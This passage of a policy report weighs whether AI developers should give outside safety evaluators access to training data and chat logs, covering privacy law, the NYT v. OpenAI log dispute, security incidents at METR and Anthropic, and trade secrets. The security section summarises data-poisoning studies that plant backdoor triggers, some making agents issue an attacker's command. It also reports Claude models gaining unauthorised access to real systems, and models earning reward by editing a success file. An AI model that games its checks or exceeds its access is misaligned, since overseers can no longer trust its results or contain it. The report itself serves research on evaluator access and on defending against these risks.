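The developer must also tell people which recipients, or at least what kinds of recipients, will get their data. The law makes an exception for scraped data where informing everyone would take disproportionate effort, but not for data collected directly from users. The European Court of Justice considered this duty in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. An EU banking authority had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a failed bank, then passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The court held, as Constantin explains, that the duty to inform applies before any transfer and depends on what the collector knows, regardless of whether the recipient can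 identify anyone. By that reasoning, a developer that plans to show chats to evaluators should tell users so when it collects the chats, even if the evaluators will see only coded versions.

The developer and the evaluator also have to settle their legal relationship. An evaluator that handles data purely on the developer's instructions is a "processor" and needs a contract that says so. One that decides what to look for and why is probably a "controller", which must establish its own legal basis for using the data and has its own duties to the people in it. The processor arrangement is simpler, but it becomes harder to use as the evaluation becomes more independent. Sending data to an evaluator outside Europe triggers further rules.

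In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, issued an opinion that regulators can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The developer has to show that the chance of extracting personal data, whether by attacking the weights or by querying the model, is insignificant, given all the means somebody is reasonably likely to use. The opinion also lists factors in the balance of interests, including whether the data was public, where it came from, and whether people could have expected the use. It barely covers giving datasets to evaluators, but the same factors would favour sharing old web pages over sharing chats.

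The opinion also makes extraction tests more important to developers. A developer that tells a regulator its model is anonymous needs evidence, and an outside extraction test that used the corpus would provide good evidence.

### The dispute over 20 million ChatGPT logs

An American court has examined the privacy objection in detail, although the people asking for the data were opponents in a lawsuit and not safety evaluators. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training on its articles without permission, and other news organisations joined. They wanted chat logs to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. (The plaintiffs have also inspected training data, on machines that OpenAI provided.)

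The first demand, in May 2025, was for 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. That month the court also ordered OpenAI to preserve logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Willison noted in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered even temporary chats, which OpenAI had been keeping for 30 days. A dispute about access thus made OpenAI store more private data. OpenAI says that it fought the order and later restored users' control over their chats.

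By July the plaintiffs were asking for 120 million logs. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, and they accepted, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The random sample covered December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), and left out business and education customers. In October, OpenAI proposed instead to search the 20 million itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works, which it said would protect users better.

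Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI on November 7 to produce the whole sample. OpenAI objected in a letter that courts don't let people who sue Google look through the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users (quoted in Willison, 2025). Wang refused to reconsider. She found that OpenAI had failed to show how the order endangered users' privacy, given the removal of identifying details and the court's existing limits on what the plaintiffs could do with the material (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, 2025).

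District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. National Law Review reports that he accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests but thought the safeguards were enough. OpenAI was handing over 20 million of its tens of billions of logs, with identifying details removed and under a protective order. Stein distinguished an earlier case about secretly recorded phone calls, because ChatGPT users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily. He also found no rule requiring the court to choose the least intrusive method. He considered conversations that copied none of the articles relevant too, because they could support OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair.

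OpenAI complied, but the court called the sample unusable because it had so many redactions, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reciting books and articles (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

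In July the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for concealing evidence. OpenAI had repeatedly said that it couldn't search its training data and logs for their articles, and they allege that one of its engineers, Vincent Monaco, contradicted this under oath. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026) quotes the motion, with the engineer's key admission blacked out. Сизов reports a further allegation, that OpenAI had already built a set of about 78 million de-identified chats for its own use before the Times sued. OpenAI calls the accusations "blatantly false" and an attempt to invade the privacy of people who have nothing to do with the case (O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). Wang responded by telling the two sides to propose a timetable for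 their arguments. As of early November, the court had not ruled on the main question, whether the training was fair use (Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

An evaluator could offer much the same protections that satisfied the court: a small sample, filtered in advance, and strict limits on its use. It would usually have less reason than a newspaper to use the chats against OpenAI. But a court can punish a party that breaks a protective order, while a developer whose evaluator breaks a contract can mostly sue for damages afterwards. OpenAI was also under compulsion from the court, whereas a developer that shares chats voluntarily has to justify that decision to its users.

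OpenAI's rejected offer to run the searches itself is similar to what developers offer evaluators. According to National Law Review, when one side controls the search tool and the matching rules, the other may be unable to tell whether the results are complete. The allegations about OpenAI's search abilities, if true, are a good example of this problem.

### Outsiders already read chats

Developers already let some outsiders read conversations. According to 404 Media reporting summarised by Constantin, OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT chats and rate the replies, a project known internally as Project Lily. Anthropic also has human reviewers read chats from users who have turned on the relevant setting, and says it removes account identifiers first. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information contractors see, but lets those who work on personalised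 AI see some of it.

If several hundred contractors can read users' chats under confidentiality rules, a handful of vetted evaluators could too, and their work would expose fewer conversations. This makes it hard for a developer to argue that no outsider could read chats safely. Yet evaluators who have worked inside AI companies have had no access to customer data.

The comparison doesn't show that users are happy with either arrangement. When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that humans may read their chats, the company replied only after publication, pointing to a help page. In September 2026, two users filed a proposed class action over the review of chats by "strangers" at outside companies (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). A developer facing such a suit has an understandable reason not to let another group read chats, at least until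 it has clearly told users who already does.

### Summaries in place of conversations

Developers can answer many questions about how people use a model without anyone reading the chats. Anthropic built a tool for this called Clio, which Alex Tamkin and colleagues described in December 2024. Claude, instructed to leave out private details, first writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user wanted. Software sorts similar descriptions into clusters, and Claude gives each cluster a title and a summary. Clio then discards clusters that come from too few users or conversations, and Claude checks the remaining summaries for anything that could identify a person. An analyst might see that thousands of people asked for help with a visa application, without seeing any of their messages.

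The researchers tested Clio on almost 20,000 invented conversations whose topics they knew, and it recovered the mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy. On real traffic, it exposed a network of accounts using Claude to write spam for search engines, although each message looked harmless by itself.

OpenAI took a similar approach in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues. Automated classifiers labelled a large sample of messages by topic and purpose, and no researcher read them. To compare use across occupations, the team combined the labels with job data in a locked computing environment that released results only for groups of at least 100 people. (Differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee, by mathematically limiting how much any one person's data can affect a result.)

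Discarding small clusters protects people with unusual problems, but it also hides unusual misuse. If the minimum were 50 users, ten people asking for help with a nerve agent would not appear in the results. Anthropic deals with this by letting authorised safety staff trace suspicious clusters back to accounts, but an outside evaluator could not do the same without seeing personal data.

The evaluator also has to trust the model that writes the summaries, which is a problem if the evaluation is meant to find out whether that model, or a closely related one, behaves badly. The evaluator could test the summaries by adding invented conversations to the logs, a few of them alarming, and checking whether the summaries mention the alarming ones.

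## Security risks of letting data leave the company

The security objection to sharing training data depends on the claims that attackers could do harm with the data and that they could steal it more easily from an evaluator than from the developer. The first claim is weak for most of a pretraining corpus but strong for some small post-training datasets. The second is probably true, though hackers also break into developers' systems.

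### Planting documents in a corpus

Data poisoning means planting material in training data to change how a model trained on it behaves. Anyone can put a page on the web, and a developer's crawler may copy it into the pretraining corpus. The attacker usually wants to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests because the testers don't know the trigger.

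Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the corpus, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data to make the models produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They repeated every combination three times, training 72 models in all.

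The researchers then gave the models 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is higher for less predictable text, and a rise of 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The 250 documents made up about 420,000 of its 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016 percent.

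In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an open model from Meta to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

Gibberish is a mild form of sabotage. The study also used models that were small by commercial standards and didn't test whether the backdoors would survive post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a more dangerous kind of backdoor can survive it. They poisoned 0.1 percent of a 100-billion-token corpus, pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on it, and used clean post-training data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. For 92.7 percent of test prompts containing the more effective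 of two triggers, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. The other trigger worked on 10.5 percent. When the team cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the weaker trigger still worked on 1.4 percent of prompts, though they trained only one model this way.

### How much seeing the corpus would help an attacker

Hu and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the rest of the training data, the design of the model or its post-training. The attack still worked, so keeping the training data secret offers little defence against poisoning.

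A leaked corpus could still help an attacker. According to Anthropic's summary of the 2025 study, the main obstacle for attackers is getting material they control into the training data at all. The number of documents matters less, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. The leaked corpus would show which sites the developer copies and what sort of text gets past its filters. Attackers who had already planted pages could also check whether the developer had collected them.

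An attacker can guess some of a developer's sources without stealing the training data. Developers have long trained on Wikipedia, for example, and Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of its tokens. That would poison about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a public corpus. A stolen corpus also comes too late to help poison a model already trained on it, and it could help with the next model only to the extent that the developer keeps using the same sources and filters. Developers therefore have more reason to guard their filtering rules than the web pages themselves.

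An attacker who obtained a list of the hazardous documents missed by a filter like the one O'Brien and colleagues tested would learn what dangerous knowledge the model may have picked up. An estimate that the filter missed, say, 2 percent of hazardous documents would reveal much less and would be enough for many evaluators.

Poisoning is also a reason to let evaluators examine the data. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the model. Testing the model alone may not reveal the poisoning, because the poisoned models in the 2026 experiments did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests of ability and almost never issued the attacker's command without the trigger.

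Finding the poison in the data is also hard. If an attacker has hidden 250 documents in a corpus of ten billion, a random sample of 10,000 has about a one in 4,000 chance of including any of them. As with the abuse images in LAION-5B, a useful check has to cover the whole corpus, and the evaluator would need some idea of what to look for. Hu and colleagues warn that poison written as ordinary prose gives filters little to detect. An evaluator might therefore miss it too, but a second team with different search methods would improve the chance of finding it.

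### Hazardous examples and records of refusals

Some much smaller datasets are more dangerous to share. A developer has to collect dangerous requests, and sometimes answers to them, to teach a model to refuse such requests or to train a filter that blocks them. Souly and colleagues needed both requests and answers for their fine-tuning experiment, and got the harmful answers from models whose safeguards no longer worked. A large developer's collection on biological weapons could be far more useful to a criminal than theirs, especially if experts had written or corrected the answers.

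The documents that a pretraining filter removes could be hazardous for a similar reason. A developer that had ranked them by danger would have saved an attacker much of the work of finding the harmful ones, even though most may be harmless, as many of those flagged in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment were, and the rest may already be online. A dataset like this might be small enough to copy in minutes, and a company can't make stolen instructions useless the way it can a stolen password.

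Few evaluators need to read such material in full. They can check what safety training covers using a list of topics with the number of examples for each, or a sample of requests without the answers. Specialists in biological or chemical weapons may need to see the answers, but they already handle similar material when they write and grade tests of dangerous knowledge.

Data used to train refusals is less worrying. An attacker could see from the examples which subjects, phrasings and languages the safety training covered, and so where it might have gaps. But anyone can learn a lot about a public model's refusals by asking it questions. The data would mainly save the attacker time and reduce the chance that the developer notices the probing and closes the account. Secrecy matters more for filters and monitoring systems that users can't test so freely.

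### METR's security incidents

Even a careful evaluator adds another place from which data can leak. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) makes this point about exchanges between government AI safety institutes. It puts proprietary datasets in its most restricted class, along with model weights. It advises the British and American institutes not to share anything in this class with the wider international network by default, though sharing with a particular trusted ally might still make sense.

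Suppose that every organisation with a copy of a dataset has a 5 percent chance of losing it to a thief in a given year, and that the thefts are independent. If the developer keeps the only copy, the risk is 5 percent. If it gives copies to five evaluators, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26 percent.

The 5 percent figure is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that everyone has the whole dataset. A thief could steal much less from an evaluator that has only a sample of 10,000 documents.

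METR (2026) describes two of its own security incidents in detail. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the software silently switched off the login check, which left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and stole a key that METR used to access publicly available models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations often involve very heavy use, and it had no way to set a spending limit on the key.

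In May, hackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to advanced models, began a sustained campaign against METR. They probed its public websites and tried to trick its staff into giving them access. Around the same time, a flaw in METR's public viewer for evaluation transcripts made some unpublished data accessible. The database behind the viewer should have held only results from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some sensitive model output. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The hackers had briefly probed the same part of the site, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or taken any private data.

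METR sorts the company data it holds into four classes:

| Class | What it includes | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Results and transcripts that METR has released | Already public |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results from public models, and keys to those models | An attacker stole a key |
| Sensitive model access | Output from private models, hidden reasoning, and keys to unreleased models or models without the usual safeguards | A flaw made some output reachable, with no sign that the hackers took it |
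| Highly sensitive information | Model architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents | No sign of access |

The list doesn't mention training corpora, which evaluators rarely receive. But information about training processes is in the most sensitive class, so a corpus or a detailed description of its data mixture would presumably belong there too.

In February, a month before the first incident, METR had described how it protects confidential information. It uses six confidentiality levels, from public information to information that only one internal team may see. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff refer to its maker as the "playful-panda lab" even when everyone in the conversation knows which company it is. Only the researchers evaluating a model can generate or read its outputs, and they work with a private copy of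 the analysis code. Staff must log in with a physical security key or a similar method that is hard to steal.

Many of the rules are about conversation. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. The policy warns them against confirming that METR has no access to something, because people could work out by elimination what it does have access to. It also warns them about putting sensitive details in calendar entries that appear on meeting-room screens, and about betting in public prediction markets on matters they may have inside knowledge of.

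These rules did not prevent the March theft, because the researcher had put a key on a server outside METR's systems. But separating the teams limited the damage. The researcher had no access to sensitive information, so the thief got a key to models that any paying customer could use. In May the separation failed because sensitive output had ended up in a database behind a public website. The same mistake with hazardous training examples could be much more serious.

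METR has since hired a security lead, moved its public applications to a separate environment, and added monitoring for unusual use of its keys. Most of the evidence about the incidents comes from METR itself, although an outside security firm, Calif, confirmed its findings about the March theft.

An outsider's login can be as valuable to an intruder as stolen data. In a separate case in April 2026, members of an online forum reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), one of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials. Details from a breach at Mercor, a recruiting and AI-training startup, helped them find the model. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor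 or affected its own systems.

A badly stored dataset can leak, but lending an evaluator a model also creates a risk that the model will break into other computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual cyber safeguards, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A mistake in the setup of an outside evaluation environment had let them reach the internet.

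### Developers are targets too

In October 2026 a months-old security startup called Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. According to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), the agents got in through another company's business software and reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had reached only a "limited set" of sales, HR and IT systems, after spending days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. It also said its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

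In a statement summarised by Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), Anthropic said the intruders did not reach source code, model weights or users' conversations with Claude, and accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security. The same report quotes Alex Stamos, a former director of the Stanford Internet Observatory, who called connecting outside applications to company systems a huge problem for everyone.

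The intrusion shows that a developer with far more money than METR can have weak points in ordinary office software. Developers also have many more employees, contractors and suppliers than a small nonprofit does, and more to steal. The intrusion isn't evidence that Anthropic's training data was easy to steal, since a company is likely to protect its data and model weights better than its sales records.

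Some threats come from people inside the company. Tangermann mentions the October arrest of a person accused of hiding a recording device in an OpenAI executive conference room.

An evaluator is still probably an easier target than the systems where a developer stores its training data. METR hired its security lead only after the incidents, and other small evaluators may have less protection than METR. But these few cases are too different to show how much easier it is to attack an evaluator. They are a better reason to limit what evaluators can copy than to stop them from seeing anything.

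### What on-site access removes and what it leaves

On-site access lets evaluators examine the data in the developer's offices, on the developer's machines. In March 2025, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) called on-site work the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". By August 2026, METR had spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating an incident without payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. A short visit is therefore practical, at least when the developer wants one.

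If no data leaves the building, an evaluator can't lose a copy through a forgotten server or a badly configured website. The extra risk from five more copies in the earlier calculation also disappears. Allowing logins only from the developer's own offices makes a stolen password much less useful. And if the evaluator can read the data but not change it, neither the evaluator nor someone using the evaluator's account can poison it.

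Someone who breaks into the developer's systems can still steal the corpus, whether or not an evaluator has ever seen it. On-site work may also add a risk, because visitors can overhear conversations or come across systems they didn't come to inspect. The developer can reduce that risk with a separate room, a machine that connects only to the relevant data, and a log of every search. Tlaie and Farrell recommend combining physical safeguards like these with confidentiality agreements and technical protections such as secure hardware.

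Evaluators also leave with notes, draft reports and memories. Short dangerous instructions are easy to remember, so most evaluators shouldn't see them even on site. An evaluator couldn't memorise a corpus of several trillion words, but could easily remember which sources a developer found most useful, or what share of its data was computer code. Developers fear that evaluators will pass such facts to rival companies, and keeping the data in the building does little to prevent this.

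## Trade secrets in how the data was chosen and made

Facts like these can be valuable even though most of the underlying text is free. Any company can download Common Crawl, but it doesn't have access to what a rival has learned about which pages to keep, how heavily to weight them and what to add. Engineers often call this knowledge a data recipe, and developers protect it as a trade secret.

### What goes into a data recipe

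A data recipe starts with a list of sources. Some are obvious, like Wikipedia, but a competitor might not think of others, such as a small forum for machinists that improves a model's answers about engineering.

The developer then decides on the data mixture, the proportions in which it combines the sources. Meta said in 2024 that about 50 percent of the pretraining tokens for its Llama 3 models were general knowledge, 25 percent mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent multilingual text. Far less than a quarter of the web is mathematics, so Meta must have raised that share on purpose.

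Filtering rules determine which pages are kept in the training data. A rule can be as simple as discarding pages that repeat the same line many times. Many developers also use a classifier that scores each page for quality. The trade secret then includes the examples used to train the classifier, which define "quality", and the minimum score a page needs to be kept.

Developers also make their own data. A model can write synthetic data from scratch or by rephrasing existing pages. A rival would like to know which model wrote the text, what instructions it had, and how much synthetic text the developer could use before the results got worse. Human raters compare pairs of answers under written guidelines that cover, for example, when a refusal is better than a helpful reply. Choosing practice tasks for reinforcement learning takes experience, because the tasks must be hard enough to teach the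 model something but easy enough for it to succeed sometimes.

A company's data recipe also includes what it learned from failures. If it spent a month discovering that a promising source makes its model worse, disclosing that result could save a rival a month of work.

### How much data selection is worth

Researchers can measure the value of a recipe by training the same model on different selections from the same raw text. Jeffrey Li and colleagues turned this into a competition in *DataComp-LM* (2024). Entrants choose from the same 240 trillion tokens of web text and use the same model designs and training settings, so any difference in the results comes from the selection.

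The organisers' best entry used a small classifier trained to recognise clear answers and explanations, partly with examples from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. They kept the top-scoring 10 percent of pages. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on the result scored 64 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. That was 6.6 points better than the previous best model with open training data, and training took 40 percent less computation. The two models also differed in design, so the data may not explain the whole gap.

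Guilherme Penedo and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). They trained a model of just under two billion parameters on filtered web text, and an identical one on only the pages that a classifier rated as educational. The score on ARC, a set of school science questions, rose from 46 to 57 percent, and the score on MMLU from 33 to 37 percent. To build the classifier, they had a Llama 3 model rate several hundred thousand pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They kept every page that the classifier scored at least 3.

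Changing the proportions can help even if the documents stay the same. For *DoReMi* (2023), Sang Michael Xie and colleagues used a small model to choose new proportions for the Pile, a public collection of 22 sources, and then trained an eight-billion-parameter model with them. It matched the accuracy of a model trained with the original proportions in 2.6 times fewer steps. On a training run that costs $50 million, the same improvement would save

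$50 million − $50 million / 2.6 ≈ $31 million.

A real competitor would probably save much less, because it will have tuned its own proportions more carefully than the makers of the Pile did.

In newer experiments, some of the gain comes from rewriting pages as well as choosing them. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CC* (Su and colleagues, 2024) combined several quality classifiers with rephrasing by language models. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on the best part of that dataset scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU than one trained on the *DataComp-LM* data, then only six months old. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), a three-billion-parameter model trained on rewritten web text outperformed an eight-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of an older synthetic dataset. DatologyAI, which ran that experiment, sells data curation, so it has an interest in the result.

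All these models are small by commercial standards. The leading developers presumably know how much a good recipe helps at full scale, but they don't publish that information.

Developers' spending gives a rough idea of what data is worth to them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes IBM's estimate that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. Writer, which builds models for businesses, put its own total at $7 to $8 million and listed no separate cost for data. Licences can cost far more. Reddit reported in its 2024 stock-market filing that its data-licensing contracts were worth a total of $203 million over two to three years.

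A company that learned how useful Reddit's data was to a rival would still have to pay Reddit for it, so licence fees are a poor measure of what secrecy is worth. Secrecy matters more for data that a developer made or commissioned itself, such as costly practice environments for reinforcement learning, because a thief could use copies without paying anyone.

### The legal test for a trade secret

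American federal law protects business and technical information as a trade secret if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and if it has economic value because competitors don't generally know it and couldn't readily work it out by proper means. The European Union's test is similar, and under its 2016 directive, information can be secret in the "precise configuration and assembly of its components". A data mixture can therefore qualify even if every source in it is public, though a copy of a single public source, such as Wikipedia, can't.

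Trade secret protection does not stop a rival from using the same recipe if the rival discovers it through its own experiments. American law also allows a rival to reverse engineer a product it obtained lawfully.

A company can tell outsiders a trade secret without losing it, provided they have a duty to keep it confidential. Otherwise it could hardly hire staff or use suppliers. The leading American case happens to concern safety data. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered health and safety studies of pesticides that Monsanto had submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency. The Court held that a company loses its property right in a secret when it discloses it to people with no obligation to protect it. For studies submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality, Monsanto could be entitled to compensation if the agency revealed them.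 It had no such claim for studies submitted after Congress changed the law in 1978, because by then it knew that the agency might disclose them. (xAI has raised a trade-secret objection of its own in a suit against a California disclosure law.)

An evaluator's confidentiality agreement should therefore state what is secret, forbid using it for anything but the evaluation, and last as long as the information has value. Some American courts have held that a secret lost its protection when the agreement covering it expired.

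If an evaluator broke its agreement and published a recipe, the developer could sue the evaluator, but competitors who innocently read it might be free to use it. Trade-secret law thus gives developers a strong reason not to publish their recipes, but very little reason to refuse an evaluator who has signed an agreement. They are left with the practical worry that somebody will break the agreement or that they won't be able to prove it.

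### How developers stopped describing their data

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 included a table of the model's training data. About 60 percent of the text processed during training came from a filtered version of Common Crawl and 3 percent from Wikipedia. The paper was already vague about two collections of books, identified only as "Books1" and "Books2". In February 2023, Meta published a similar table for its first LLaMA model.

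The report on GPT-4 followed a month later. The report said that the data included publicly available and licensed material, but OpenAI declined to describe how it had built the dataset, citing competition and the safety implications of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time. The report also said that OpenAI planned to give more technical details to outside parties, who would advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

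By 2024, AI developers normally withheld their training data. Harrington and Vermeulen's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) examined six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found that the leading ones gave researchers no access to training data, for competitive, legal and reputational reasons. Meta, which had given percentages for Llama 3's training data, released no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Google published its Gemini 2.5 report so late that British lawmakers questioned the delay.

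Researchers at Stanford and other universities track this more systematically in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives companies one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose. In the latest edition, from December 2025, twelve points are for how a company acquired its data, including its five largest sources of each type and the instructions it gave to people who wrote or rated examples. Another five are for the data's size, languages and subject areas, whether any third party has direct access to it, and whether an outsider could replicate it.

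| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 companies | 31% | 15% |

Data properties had the lowest average score of any category. Eight of the 13 companies earned none of its five points, including any for letting a third party see the data.

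Companies' average overall score on Stanford CRFM's Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The researchers had made the 2025 test harder and kept only nine of the 100 items the same, so the fall doesn't prove that companies became much more secretive. Some companies did withdraw information they had once disclosed, but the consistently poor scores for training data in all three years are a more reliable finding. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes training data as continuing "to be opaque".

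Developers of downloadable models often don't disclose how they chose and made their data either. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of 16 notable open releases came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires. The Allen Institute for AI does publish the data for Olmo 3, but it is a nonprofit and doesn't depend on selling access to its models.

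IBM's full marks show that a company can disclose its recipe and keep selling models. IBM probably has less to lose than OpenAI, since it sells fairly small models to corporate customers who value the documentation. Still, Wan and colleagues conclude that the wide spread of scores reflects companies' own choices as well as the pressures they all face. They also attribute secrecy about training data to copyright lawsuits, and mention competition mainly as a reason for secrecy about computing power. If they are right, developers are withholding some of what they call trade secrets to avoid being sued.

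### Secrets that also bear on risk

Some details of a training data recipe would help a competitor a great deal but hardly help a safety evaluator. Suppose a developer runs 200 small experiments at $20,000 each and finds that its model reasons best when mathematics makes up 12 percent of the last stage of pretraining, instead of 5 percent. Finding that figure cost $4 million, but a rival who learned it could use it immediately. An evaluator can measure the model's mathematical ability by testing it, so withholding the figure does little harm to anyone's understanding of the risks.

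Suppose the developer has also paid $8 million for 4,000 practice tasks in which the model breaks into simulated computer networks, each with a program that checks whether it succeeded. A rival would want these at least as much. But an evaluator also has good reasons to see them, starting with finding out which kinds of attack the developer trained the model to carry out. If the tasks closely resemble the evaluator's own hacking tests, the model's scores on those tests will be misleading. If some of the checking programs are faulty, the model may have earned rewards by cheating, for instance by editing the file that records success, and may have learned to cheat in other settings.

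This is where commercial secrecy and safety conflict. A summary would settle part of the disagreement, because the developer could list the types of attack with the number of tasks for each. It wouldn't reveal faulty checkers that the developer had missed. For that, the evaluator needs to read some of the tasks, though not all 4,000. If 3 percent of the checkers reward cheating, the chance that a random sample of 100 tasks includes at least one of them is about

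1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

The evaluator would see one task in 40. A competitor who obtained the sample would learn how the developer designs its tasks, but would still have to build thousands of its own.

The evaluator has to draw the sample, because the developer could leave out embarrassing tasks. The same problem arises if the developer alone decides which facts are too commercially sensitive to show. Harrington and Vermeulen warn that developers who control access can favour research that is less threatening to their business. A company might have a sound reason for leaving something out, as Anthropic may have had when it excluded information about its models' architecture, but an evaluator can't judge the reason without seeing the material.

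### Auditors, suppliers and former employees

Companies in other industries routinely let outsiders see valuable secrets. Ernst & Young has for years audited Apple, Alphabet and Amazon, which compete in several markets. Professional rules forbid its accountants to reveal one client's confidential information to another, and a firm that did so would soon lose clients. American bank examiners work inside the largest banks and see their loan books and internal risk models. A federal employee who discloses a trade secret without authorisation can go to prison for up to a year.

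These systems sometimes fail. In 2014 a Goldman Sachs banker who had been an examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York obtained confidential documents from a former colleague there. Both men pleaded guilty, and Goldman paid regulators more than $80 million. Neither banks nor regulators concluded that examiners should stop seeing confidential records.

The comparison with bank examiners and auditors is imperfect because a bank can't refuse its examiners, whereas most AI evaluators need the developer's invitation. A small nonprofit evaluator that leaks a secret also can't pay as much in damages as a large accounting firm could. And a company's past accounts are less useful to a competitor than a working recipe for training data.

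AI developers already share much of this knowledge with their suppliers, though. Companies such as Mercor and Scale AI recruit people to write and rate training examples for several developers at once, so they know what each developer asks for. In 2026, hackers breached Mercor through a corrupted version of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source program. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, because the breach might have exposed their training methods (The Next Web, *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk*, 2026). A year earlier, Google and OpenAI had pulled back from Scale AI after Meta bought nearly half of it.

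Developers could say that these episodes prove their point, since both suppliers proved risky. They clearly take the danger seriously and aren't just using it as an excuse with evaluators. But they still use outside suppliers because they need the data. An evaluator who reads a sample under supervision would know far less than a supplier that makes thousands of examples, so it is hard to justify refusing the evaluator for secrecy alone.

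### How easily AI know-how travels

The developers' best answer is that AI know-how is unusually easy to transfer. A drug company that learns a rival's manufacturing process may still need years to build a factory and get approval, while an AI company with enough computing power could use a better data mixture in its next training run. The developer that lost the secret might never find out, because the rival also keeps its data secret.

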